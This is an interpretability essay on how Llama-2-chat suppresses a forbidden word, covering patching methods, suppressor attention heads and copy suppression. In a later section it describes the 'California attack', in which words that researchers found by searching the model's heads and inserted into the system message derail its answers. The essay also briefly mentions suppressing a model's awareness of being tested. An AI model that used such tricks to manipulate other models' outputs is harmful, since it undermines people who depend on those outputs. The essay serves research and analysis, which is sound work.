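Components can interact even when the method prevents them from influencing one another, because their outputs are combined in the last step, where LayerNorm and softmax are nonlinear. Suppose that two heads leave the logit for "California" alone and each raise the logit for "Nevada" by 2, and that "Nevada" starts with a tenth of the weight $\sum_{j \neq a} e^{x_j}$ of all the alternatives. Either head alone lowers the log-odds of "California" by only 0.49 nats, because "Nevada" starts with such a small share of that weight. Both together lower them by 1.85 nats,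 nearly twice the sum of the separate effects.

Other kinds of patching show similar gaps. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, and the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in general, the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. A single component's interaction with the rest of the network depends on how much the change of prompt moves both the component and the rest of the network, and on how nonlinear the later computation is. If the later computation were linear, the interaction would be zero.

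By this rule, first-order patching should be less affected by interactions than most methods, because only the last step comes after the patch. That fits the close agreement for small sets. The top 35 components may still not be the smallest set that would work. Checking just the pairs in the 7b model would mean testing 558,096 combinations.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report a case in which replacing the outputs of some heads had a larger effect than replacing those of all heads. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from a prompt with different names lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68 logits. Replacing only the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for the task lowered it by about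 4.7.

### Full activation patching and ablation

First-order patching is a restricted version of full activation patching, a more common technique that inserts an activation from one run into another and recomputes everything after the patched component. Full patching therefore also measures the indirect effects that first-order patching leaves out. The causal tracing of Meng and colleagues is one form of full patching.

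Ablation removes a component's output instead of exchanging it, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a head's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is how the model's output changes when researchers change the head's output only at the very end of the model. The total effect also includes the head's indirect effect through later components.

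| Method | What replaces the component's output | Do later components react? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order patching | Its output on the other prompt | No | Direct effect of the difference between prompts |
| Full activation patching | Its output on the other prompt | Yes | Total effect of the difference between prompts |
| Ablation (usual form) | Zero or an average | Yes | Total effect of everything the component does |

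For the forbidden fact task, patching has a clear advantage over ablation. A head might help the model answer in English, with a single word, or with the name of a place, and ablating the head could disrupt any of these functions. Patching swaps the head's output between two prompts that differ only in the forbidden word, which leaves the functions shared by both prompts mostly intact.

Ablation can also push a network into states that don't occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda raise this concern about any intervention that feeds the model unfamiliar inputs, and they found tentative evidence for it when they added random noise to a prompt's embeddings. In normal runs of the John and Mary task, the heads that copy the right name put an average of 58% of their attention on it. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones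 instead, which is roughly what the competing and non-competing prompts do.

Their advice on metrics matters even more here because it concerns components that push down the right answer. In one of their tests, the altered prompt left the right answer with a probability of only 3%. No component could lower it by more than three percentage points, so they missed a head known to hurt performance. They did detect it when they measured a difference in logits. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using log-odds and by starting from a run in which the answer has a probability above 50%.

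Full patching can also mislead, because networks can compensate for damage. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. If the first throw is taken away, the second still breaks the bottle. In GPT-2 small, some backup heads copy the right name only after researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of a lost effect. A head with a direct effect of 1 nat would then seem to have an effect of only 0.3 nats.

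First-order patching doesn't trigger backups, so it shows more clearly which components suppress the answer in a normal run. But it poorly predicts the effect of removing one of them.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to produce it, while patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Wang and colleagues calculate their scores by patching from the competing run into the non-competing one, so their finding about the 35 components is about sufficiency.

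How much the direction of patching matters depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used full patching to rank attention heads in both directions. For GPT-2 small, on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.996). For GPT-2 medium, on the John and Mary task with all the names replaced, the correlation was only 0.15. The forbidden fact prompts also differ by a single word, but swapping "floor" for "California" is a bigger change than adding an "s", so the two directions may agree less than they did on the grammar task.

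### The last step and what triggers it

First-order patching finds the components that write the suppression into the output, but it can miss the earlier components that trigger them. Suppose a head in layer 10 detects that the forbidden word is also the answer, and this causes a head in layer 18 to push that answer down. The layer-18 head gets a large score, but the layer-10 head may get none, even though the suppression wouldn't happen without it.

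Ranking heads by their direct effect on the output can miss a head that acts through later heads. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found such a head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, while studying how the model comes to refuse politically sensitive questions. The head contributed less than 1% of the direct effect and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads, but disabling it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

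The forbidden fact experiment misses parts of the mechanism, partly because its 1,057 components are only those at the last position. The same heads and MLP layers also process every earlier token, including the word "California" in the instruction, but the ranking excludes that processing.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between two prompts, and both prompts here contain a ban. A component that responds to the words "you are not allowed to say" would produce much the same output in both runs and score close to zero, even if the model couldn't obey the ban without it.

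Work on negation suggests that much can happen before the last step. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". They patched the attention paths between groups of words in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The path from "not" directly to the last position had little effect. Most of the influence of "not" went first to words like "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then to the last position, in layers 22 to 25. First-order patching at the last position would miss the first part of that route.

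Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar relay in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention first carries "not" to the concept it negates, and heads in the middle layers then move the result to the last position. They relied partly on path patching, which changes what one component passes to one other component. First-order patching is the special case in which the receiver is the output. Researchers could look for a trigger in Llama-2 by applying path patching to the inputs of the 28 suppressing heads.

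### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this component ranking for the forbidden fact task on a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether a current model would also need about 35 components, as Llama-2 did.

The closest study of forbidden words, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patches whole layers of Qwen2.5-7B and leaves individual heads to future work. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* ranks heads by how much more they attend to the forbidden concept when the model is told to suppress it than when it is told to suppress something unrelated. This control resembles a non-competing prompt. But attention alone doesn't show whether a head makes a word more or less likely, so the ranking can't replace a patching score.

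Yoon and colleagues used the most similar method, though they studied questions containing "not", which is a different task from a ban on a named word. They ranked attention heads by how much their attention changed, and individual MLP neurons by a fast approximation to patching. On held-out prompts, the top-ranked components had larger effects than randomly chosen ones. Testing on held-out prompts and comparing against random components would both have strengthened the Llama-2 result.

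They also measured concentration differently. The top 1% of the neurons they ranked, 3,533 in all, accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score. That total leaves out neurons that push the other way, so a small group can't appear to account for the whole effect just because the remaining neurons cancel out. By the same measure, Wang and colleagues' 35 components would have accounted for less than 100% of the suppression.

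## What the suppressing attention heads do

Of the 35 components that match the full suppression in Llama-2-7b-chat, 28 are attention heads. In the simplest account, each of these suppressor heads attends from the last position to the forbidden word in the instructions and writes the negative of that word into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues tested both parts of this account and found that it fits the strongest heads fairly well but some of the others hardly at all.

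### Where the heads look

The ten highest-ranked heads give the forbidden word an average of 19.64% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the rest. The top head, L18H9 (head 9 in layer 18, counting both from zero), gives it 57.1%. If the averages cover the same prompts, the other nine give it an average of about 15%.

A head's high attention to the forbidden word doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses that word, and it is a poor predictor of whether the model will obey. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 93% of the cases where it avoided the word and in 90% of the cases where it used it.

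### What the heads write

To test the second half of the account, Wang and colleagues examined each head's OV circuit, which determines what it writes. They fed the circuit the embedding of a single token $i$ and converted the output into log-odds for every token in the vocabulary. Let $R_h(i \to j)$ be the log-odds that head $h$ gives token $j$ after reading token $i$. The OV suppression score is

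$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[R_h(i \to i) - R_h(i \to j)\big]$$

where the average runs over random pairs of different tokens. Suppose that a head reads "California" and its output gives "California" log-odds 2 units lower than those of a typical other token. That pair contributes −2 to the score. A head that copies what it reads gets a positive score.

The top ten heads have a mean score of −1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The other heads have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.40. This difference is good evidence for the simple account because the score is computed from the weights alone, while Wang and colleagues chose the ten heads by their effect on real prompts. That choice did not guarantee that the heads' OV circuits would suppress whatever token they attend to.

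The score alone is still not enough to identify suppressor heads. If the scores of the other 1,014 heads follow a bell curve, about a hundred of them fall below −0.4, and most of those can't be among the 28.

It also uses raw token embeddings, but a head in layer 18 reads the vector at "California" after 18 layers have added their outputs to it. The head's OV circuit might turn that vector into something quite different. In GPT-2 small, the raw embedding is a poor stand-in even in early layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that the model predicted text slightly better when they deleted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. They used that layer's output as the token's "effective embedding" instead.

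They also compared their weight-based result with the head's behavior on real text. According to the weights, the head should put the token it reads among the ten tokens it lowers most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. On web text, it did so in 78.2% of the cases where it gave the token more than 10% of its attention. The approximation held up well in this test, though the test covered one head in a much smaller model.

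### Heads that don't fit the account

The averages hide large differences between heads:

| Head | Model | Place in the ranking | Attention to forbidden word | OV suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L18H9 | 7b | 1st | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27 | 7b | 12th | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| L34H6 | 13b | 2nd | 40.2% | −2.5 |
| L39H23 | 13b | 3rd | 1.04% | −0.5 |

L18H9 and L34H6 fit the simple account, but L31H27 barely attends to the forbidden word. Multiplying a head's attention to the word by its score gives a rough estimate of how much the head should lower the word by reading it in the instructions. The result is −1.4 for L18H9 and −0.00016 for L31H27, which is about 9,000 times smaller. Yet L31H27 ranks twelfth, so it must lower the odds of the answer in some other way.

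Wang and colleagues also point to L19H13, which isn't among the 28 heads even though it attends more to the forbidden word than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive OV circuit. They take this as a sign that irrelevant heads can look like relevant ones. But L31H27 is a weak standard for comparison, since the average head outside the top ten gives the forbidden word about 20 times as much attention as L31H27 does. L31H27's inclusion in the set is harder to explain than L19H13's absence.

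The ranking measures the change in a component's contribution, so a head can score negative without ever lowering the logit for the forbidden word. For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit for "California" when the prompt forbids "floor", but only 0.5 when it forbids "California", scores about −1.5. Some of the 28 heads could therefore normally help to recall the fact and simply contribute less under the ban. Such heads would not need to attend to the instructions.

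Earlier layers might also copy the identity of the forbidden word to a different position, where L31H27 reads it. Or the head could raise competing answers, which would also lower the log-odds of "California". Both poorly fitting heads in the table are in the last layer of their model, where they can use what all the earlier layers have computed. Wang and colleagues don't say which explanation is right.

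Heads in GPT-2 small show how one head can make another contribute less. In the John and Mary task, the model has to avoid the name that appears twice. Four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 change the query of a later head, which then attends less to the repeated name and copies the other one. They do this without directly lowering the repeated name's score. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that this signal depends on position. They replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along a single direction and varied its size. Moving from one end of the scale to the other switched the later head from avoiding the first name in the sentence to avoiding the second.

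If Llama-2 has heads that shift later heads' attention away from "Golden Gate Bridge" in this way, first-order patching would attribute the drop in "California" to the later heads.

### How a head finds the forbidden word

Heads like L18H9 pick out the right word among the dozens of tokens in the prompt. To learn how, Wang and colleagues ran four tests on the queries and keys that determine where a head attends.

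In the first experiment, researchers kept L18H9's query fixed and computed the key for the forbidden word from that word's vector at earlier layers. The head reached its usual attention only when the key came from later versions of the vector. The word "California" alone doesn't draw the head's attention, so layers before L18H9 must add something to the word's vector, perhaps a sign that the instruction forbids it.

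The second test kept the key fixed and took the query from earlier layers. The head again depended on the processing this skipped, so components before the head must also prepare the last position to attend to the word.

Wang and colleagues next took the query from a competing run, which forbids the correct answer, and paired it with the key of the forbidden word from a run that forbids a different word. If L18H9's attention were specific to the word the model was about to say, it should have dropped for the substitute. But on prompts where the head attended strongly to the original forbidden word, it also attended strongly to the substitute. They conclude that the attention is not semantically specific, meaning it doesn't depend on which word the instruction forbids.

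The template always puts the forbidden word at the same place in the system message, so a head could find it from its position alone. A final experiment tested this by randomising the position information in the keys. Attention still correlated strongly with ordinary attention, so the heads are unlikely to find the word this way.

Another result seems to contradict the third test. The top suppressor heads attend most to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, less when it is a wrong answer of the right type, such as "Nevada", and least when it is unrelated, such as "floor". If a head's behavior didn't depend on which word was forbidden, its attention shouldn't vary this way.

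The two results are compatible because the swap test measures a correlation, and a correlation stays the same if every value falls by the same amount. Suppose that on three prompts a head gives the real forbidden word 40%, 60% and 80% of its attention, and gives a substitute 20%, 36% and 60%. On the log-odds scale, each value for the substitute is about 1 nat lower. The correlation is almost perfect even though the head attends less to the substitute on every prompt.

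L18H9 could therefore attend mainly to whichever word the instruction forbids, and attend more strongly when that word matches the answer the model is about to give. The extra attention might come from the query, if the last position already encodes that the answer is forbidden, or from a match between the forbidden word and the expected answer. I lean towards a match, at least as part of the explanation, because of the gap between "Nevada" and "floor". The model can say "California" under either ban, so the last position should represent much the same answer in both cases, and the main difference is the forbidden word.

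Wang and colleagues infer that the ban alone can't determine where every head attends. Despite what they describe as a moderate amount of effort, they didn't fully work out the attention mechanism of a single suppressor head. The same tests on other heads gave varied results, so even a complete explanation of L18H9 might not apply to the others.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2

A suppressing head in a smaller model is much better understood, and it relies on this kind of match. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small, a model without chat training. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt, and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

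They tested the attention half by giving the head a query made from a single predicted token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to the key for that same token. They then removed everything L10H7 did except copy suppression. Across ordinary web text, the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

Rebuilding the head's query using only the direction of the predicted token often sharply reduced attention to the important words. Something else in the query also affects attention, but what it represents is unknown.

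Copy suppression complicates the forbidden fact task because a competing prompt mentions "California" in order to forbid it, while the matching non-competing prompt doesn't mention it. A copy-suppressing head would lower the word's logit in the competing prompt even if the instruction didn't forbid the word. Comparing the two prompts therefore can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it. Researchers could separate these effects with a third prompt that mentions "California" without forbidding it. An attack on these heads uses the same kind of mention.

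I doubt a mention accounts for most of the effect. In the John and Mary task, GPT-2's negative heads make the name the model is about to copy less likely, but not by enough to change its top answer, which is a far smaller effect than a thousandfold cut in the odds. The swap test also counts against pure copy suppression in L18H9, since a head that responded only to the predicted word would attend little to "floor". The Llama-2 head seems to respond both to a word's role in the instruction and, more weakly, to its match with the coming answer.

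The GPT-2 work suggests that similar vectors alone may not explain why Llama-2 avoids "Futbol" and "FOOT" along with "Football". In GPT-2, L10H7 also suppresses tokens related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as a plural, a different capitalisation or another form of the same verb. The two tokens' vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.52, where 1 means that they point the same way. McDougall and colleagues conclude that vector similarity only partly explains why suppression spreads to related tokens.

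This kind of suppression also depends on earlier components, because once one head has lowered a word's score, later heads have less to suppress. When researchers remove L10H7 from GPT-2 small, a second negative head, L11H10, tends to compensate. Some of Llama-2's 28 suppressing heads may compensate for one another in the same way.

### Negative heads and correct facts

Heads like L10H7 first attracted attention in work on factual recall because they seemed to favor true answers. Researchers gave models a false statement and then asked for the fact, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer, but strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 makes the correct answer more common. Some researchers therefore thought that these heads selectively suppress falsehoods.

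Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced that result in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word. GPT-2 answered 412 of 10,000 prompts correctly without the change and 5,274 when the attention was multiplied by 10. Multiplying it by 100 mostly broke the model, which then answered only 70 correctly.

The heads suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. When the researchers replaced the falsehood in the prompt with the correct fact, strengthening the heads still made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time at five times the normal attention, and less than 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B, another open model without chat training, also fell below 70% when they strengthened its equivalent heads tenfold, often answering "the" or "also" instead.

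That last experiment resembles a competing prompt, because the correct answer is already in the text and a head that responds to its presence makes the model less likely to output it. But the prompt doesn't forbid anything. So a network can have heads capable of suppressing a correct answer without having any mechanism devoted to obedience, and a chat model could use them.

Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's effect can depend on the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favours the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is almost zero (0.03), but the standard deviation is 0.78. A ranking by average effect could miss such a head. The OV suppression score could miss it too, because it averages over random tokens, few of which are plausible answers.

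Suppressing heads also appear in newer models, though the evidence comes from a different task. Yoon and colleagues found a head in Gemma 3 12B that suppresses the original answer to a question when "not" is added to it. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers suppresses the negated answer only weakly.

### When suppressing heads form

GPT-2 and Pythia are trained only to predict text, so it isn't obvious why they would develop heads that suppress their own predictions. McDougall and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Raising a correct prediction from 99% to 99.9% barely lowers a model's loss, but a confident mistake raises it sharply, so negative heads might form to reduce overconfidence. Most words also become more likely once a text has used them, so early heads may learn to repeat words too readily, and negative heads might instead correct this. In models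 that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, negative heads might offset each token's built-in tendency to predict itself.

They suggested testing the idea about naive copying by checking whether negative heads appear during training at the same time as copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have since tracked both through the training of three Pythia models, using the John and Mary task.

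For a period early in training, all three models prefer the wrong name. The model with 160 million parameters does worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it ranks the correct name above the repeated one only 31.7% of the time. Its general ability to predict text keeps improving during this period.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the errors to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output followed the new name. Then they looked at L8H9, the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the fully trained model, and measured how much it lowers that name at earlier points in training:

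| Point in training (160M model) | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Transplanting this head's final weights into the model at step 2,000, with everything else unchanged, closed 35% of the gap between the early model's preference for the correct name and the final model's. Equivalent transplants in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters closed 68% and 41%. Other parts of the model also contribute, since the fully trained 160M model was still 78% accurate when the head's output was replaced with an average.

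The order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct naive copying. Overconfidence looks less likely as the cause, because at the lowest point the model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, far from the range where extra confidence stops helping. But other kinds of text may have driven the head's development, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Pythia uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which rules out the self-prediction theory as a general explanation. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first.

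Llama-2 also learned to predict text before its chat training, so some of its suppressor heads may have formed before it could follow instructions. Chat training might then have changed earlier layers to mark forbidden words so that these existing heads respond to them. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by computing the same attention figures and OV scores for the version of Llama-2 without chat training.

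### Components that raise the forbidden word

Llama-2's "Waluigi components" raise the probability of the correct answer when the prompt forbids it. They could counteract the instruction specifically, or just keep probabilities from becoming extreme.

In an online discussion, a researcher who worked on copy suppression raised the second possibility, that the Waluigi components might only calibrate the output. GPT-2's negative heads had also seemed to work against particular tasks, such as choosing the right name, but turned out to do something more general. Wang and colleagues had said in reply to an earlier question that the Waluigi components consistently raise the forbidden word. That is true under both readings, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

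A single head can affect calibration. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more confident, but L10H7 reduces its confidence more than any other head. When McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7's direct effect on the output, the model went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect of copy suppression.

The final-layer dampening that Lv and colleagues describe could also produce Waluigi components. In the models they studied, most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt and promote common words such as "and" and "a", which lowers the probability of the correct answer. The last MLP layer also pushes the prediction towards an average word. Counteracting both effects in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.5% to 25.9%.

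If this dampening grows with the model's confidence, the last layer would lower "California" more on a non-competing prompt, where the model strongly favours it, than on a competing prompt, where the suppressor heads have already lowered it. Patching the last layer's output from the competing run into the non-competing run would then raise "California", and the last layer would appear in the ranking as a component that opposes the ban.

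Ordinary copying is an even simpler explanation. A competing prompt contains the word "California" and its non-competing partner doesn't, so any head that tends to repeat words from the prompt will raise "California" more on the competing prompt, even if it doesn't respond to the ban. Such heads are common in language models.

A copying head should raise "California" whenever the prompt mentions it, whether or not the prompt forbids it, whereas a calibrating component should raise it only when other components have pushed it far down. If a component raised the word only when the prompt forbade it, even when the word was still fairly likely, that would be much better evidence that the component works against the instruction.

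## The California attack and whether the mechanism can be fully explained

Llama-2's suppressor heads sometimes suppress a word that the prompt doesn't forbid. Wang and colleagues showed this with the bridge prompt that forbids "floor", to which Llama-2-7b-chat normally answers "California" with 96.3% probability. In what they called the California attack, they added "from California" to the system message, so that it began "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and the model answered "San Francisco".

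The odds of the correct answer went from 26 to 1 in favour to almost 5 to 1 against, which is about a 120-fold drop:

$$\frac{0.963/0.037}{0.177/0.823} \approx \frac{26.0}{0.215} \approx 121$$

In base-10 log-odds this is 2.1 units, about two-thirds of the average drop when a prompt really does forbid the answer.

### How the attack works

The researchers found the attack by searching for the token embeddings that the suppressor heads attend to most. The top head, L18H9, attends strongly to "California" and much less to "floor", and its OV circuit tends to suppress whatever word the head attends to. When both words are in the prompt, the head suppresses "California", even though the instruction forbids "floor".

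A token's vector can only hold information from that token and the ones before it. "From California" is in the opening sentence and the ban comes at the end of the system message, so the vector for "California" can't contain any sign of a ban. L18H9 therefore doesn't need such a sign to attend to a word, though one may strengthen its attention in ordinary cases.

The attack also shows that mentioning a word can cause a drop even when the prompt doesn't forbid that word. A typical mention would probably cause a much smaller drop, because the researchers picked these words for their effect on the heads.

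To see which components were responsible, they patched some of the suppressing components and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

| Prompt | Probability of "California" | Odds | Share of lost log-odds restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "floor" forbidden, no attack | 96.3% | 26.0 | n/a |
| With "from California" added | 17.7% | 0.22 | 0% |
| Attack, top head patched | 37.3% | 0.59 | 21% |
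| Attack, top three heads patched | 59.9% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Attack, top three heads and four MLP layers patched | 94.3% | 16.5 | 91% |

Seven components account for nearly all of the attack's effect, and they belong to the same set that suppresses an answer when the prompt actually forbids it. This makes it unlikely that the model is simply responding to "from California" by naming a city.

The four MLP layers matter more than the change in probability indicates. Patching the three heads recovers over half of the lost percentage points but only 40% of the lost log-odds, and adding the MLP layers recovers another 50% of the log-odds. These layers can respond to the added words only through information that attention has moved to the last position. The researchers had set MLP layers aside because they knew of little earlier work on reverse-engineering them, so they located this half of the effect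 without explaining it.

### Other words and larger models

A second attack came from the words the suppressor heads push down most. When the system message described the model as an assistant "to Trump" and the prompt asked for the 45th president of the United States, the model's top answer changed from "Trump" to "Great".

The California attack also works on the 13b model, in a prompt that forbids "table". Wang and colleagues found no attack that worked on the 70b model. One possible reason they gave is that larger models may have sturdier heuristics, and therefore cleaner suppressing components. The other is that they hadn't tried very hard, because the 70b model needs several high-end graphics processors and their software supported it poorly.

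The second reason is enough to explain the failure to find an attack on the 70b model. The researchers found the attack on the 7b model by looking inside it, and they never examined the inside of the 70b model closely. The same reason applies to ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where they also found no attack and had no access to the weights. The 70b model needs about as many components as the 7b model to match the full suppression, but that count doesn't measure how cleanly each component works.

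Even on the smaller models, the attacks are unreliable. A hosted copy of the 7b model answered "Bay" where the researchers' own copy answered "San Francisco". When the forbidden word was "cat" instead of "floor", the hosted copy also answered "San Francisco". The researchers suspected that small differences in how the two systems build the prompt were the cause, but they couldn't reproduce the hosted copy's behaviour.

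### The argument that no short explanation exists

The researchers took the attack as a hint that even this small behaviour may be impossible to explain fully in simple terms. Their argument has four steps:

1. The forbidden fact task has a trivial solution, which is to find the forbidden word in the instruction and lower its logit.
2. Llama-2 doesn't use that solution. It uses dozens of components that work in different ways, and even the strongest rely on heuristics that fail when taken alone.
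3. A faithful explanation must match what the model actually does, mistakes included, so it has to predict when the California attack works.
4. Those mistakes are so irregular that there may be no short, faithful explanation.

They connect this to computational irreducibility, an idea Stephen Wolfram developed for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to predict its behaviour is to simulate it in full. A planet's orbit is reducible, because a formula can give the planet's position a thousand years from now without working through every day in between.

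Researchers can check a single prompt by running Llama-2 on it, which takes only a moment, but claims about all prompts are harder to check. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion ways to insert two tokens at one place in the system message. If no short rule identifies the insertions that break the answer, researchers would have to run every one to be sure which ones do.

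A faithful explanation of a model is easy to give if it can be any length. The researchers imagine an engineer who claims to understand a model completely and, when asked why a jailbreak works, recites every matrix multiplication between the prompt and the reply. This account is accurate but useless. The argument therefore depends on whether an explanation can be faithful and also much shorter than the model.

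They call their conclusion a conjecture. An irreducible system can still have parts that are easy to predict, and proving that a behaviour is irreducible is roughly as hard as computing its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that length in general.

### Whether the task is really trivial

The one-line rule solves the task only for prompts built from the researchers' template. Llama-2 has to handle instructions in any wording, so it must identify which word the user is forbidding. It also avoids variants such as "Futbol" when the prompt forbids "Football".

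In an online discussion of the work, a reader argued that the mechanism probably serves more complicated behaviour, such as avoiding certain phrases in certain situations while still making sense. If so, it would be unsurprising that the mechanism is somewhat complex and also affects related words. The reader also pointed out that "California" is a strange word to forbid, and wondered whether the mechanism works better for words that people often forbid.

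One of the researchers replied that most of what people ask of language models is unnatural in this sense, because it requires a lot of generalisation from the training data. That is a good reason to study the task, but it doesn't answer the objection. If Llama-2 uses general machinery on a simple task, we shouldn't be surprised that the machinery is complex, and we shouldn't judge it against a one-line rule.

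### Whether the attack counts for or against analysis

The interpretability researcher Andy Arditi thought the attack was instead evidence that the mechanism can be explained. Wang and colleagues had examined the heads and learned what the heads attend to, which led them to prompts that fool the model. The heuristic is faulty, but people can still describe it, and describing it let them predict how the model would behave.

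In their reply, the researchers corrected a claim Arditi had quoted from the paper, that the heads favour correct answers over everything else they could attend to. They said this was their error and amended the paper. They had found that some heads suppress anything they attend to, and that certain words can attract these heads without being the forbidden word. The attack came from the exhaustive search over embeddings, not from a general principle about correct answers.

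The correction weakens Arditi's point a little, because finding a vulnerable word by search is less impressive than predicting one from theory. But the search still used the heads' internal workings, and someone who only tested prompts would have had little reason to try "from California".

The researchers replied that the answer to the main question depends on what "understanding" means. They agreed that analysis had succeeded if it means predicting some non-trivial part of the model's behaviour. But if it means a description that always predicts the most likely next token and fits in a 100-page paper, they took the attack as evidence that understanding can't be achieved. The attack works only some of the time, and they didn't believe that 100 pages would be enough to explain when it does.

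This makes the argument depend on the mistakes being irregular, rather than on their existence, since a short rule can make mistakes too. For example, the rule "Push down whatever you attend to, and attend strongly to 'California'" predicts the original attack. Evidence that many such errors follow no pattern would support irreducibility, but the researchers offer only examples and a judgement here, with no measurement.

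Such a measurement looks feasible. One could insert thousands of different words into the system messages of many prompts and record how much each insertion suppresses the correct answer. One could then test whether a simple formula predicts the results, such as a head's attention to the inserted word multiplied by how strongly its OV circuit suppresses that word. If the formula predicted 95% of cases correctly, the mechanism would be messy but largely understood. If it did little better than chance, even with terms for the other components, the pessimistic reading would be much more convincing.

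The demand to predict every token is also very strict. The researchers asked whether a network at 16-bit precision counts as a faithful description of the same network at 32-bit precision, since the two can occasionally disagree. They wanted a faithful description to cover at least jailbreaks and quirks like the California attack.

A short explanation of a whole model may never meet the strict standard. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", under which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem doesn't settle the case of word suppression, because a short account of one behaviour might fail only rarely. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the opposite view, that neural networks contain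 implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. They call their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" a conjecture that the field needs in order to succeed.

A failed first attempt to explain the mechanism in Llama-2 is weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible, because even careful work on a well-defined task can need revision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of what these networks compute, a second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found gaps in both and offered a broader account that covers them.

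Wang and colleagues concluded from the dispute that interpretability researchers should aim at specific uses and treat understanding as a means to them. Part of the field has since moved that way. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks complete explanations, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on testable tasks that stand in for future safety problems. Their example of the pragmatic kind comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found a vector that suppresses Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and used it to examine how the model behaves when that awareness is suppressed. They did this without fully explaining how the awareness arises.

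### Whether heads and layers are the right units

The claim that Llama-2 relies on dozens of different heuristics assumes that attention heads and MLP layers are sensible units to count, which Wang and colleagues themselves doubted. If one head does several unrelated jobs, or several heads share one job, a list of heads will make even a tidy computation look messy.

The first of these does happen. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. The head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its internal vectors fall into three separate clusters, one for each job. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some jobs involve several heads at once, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

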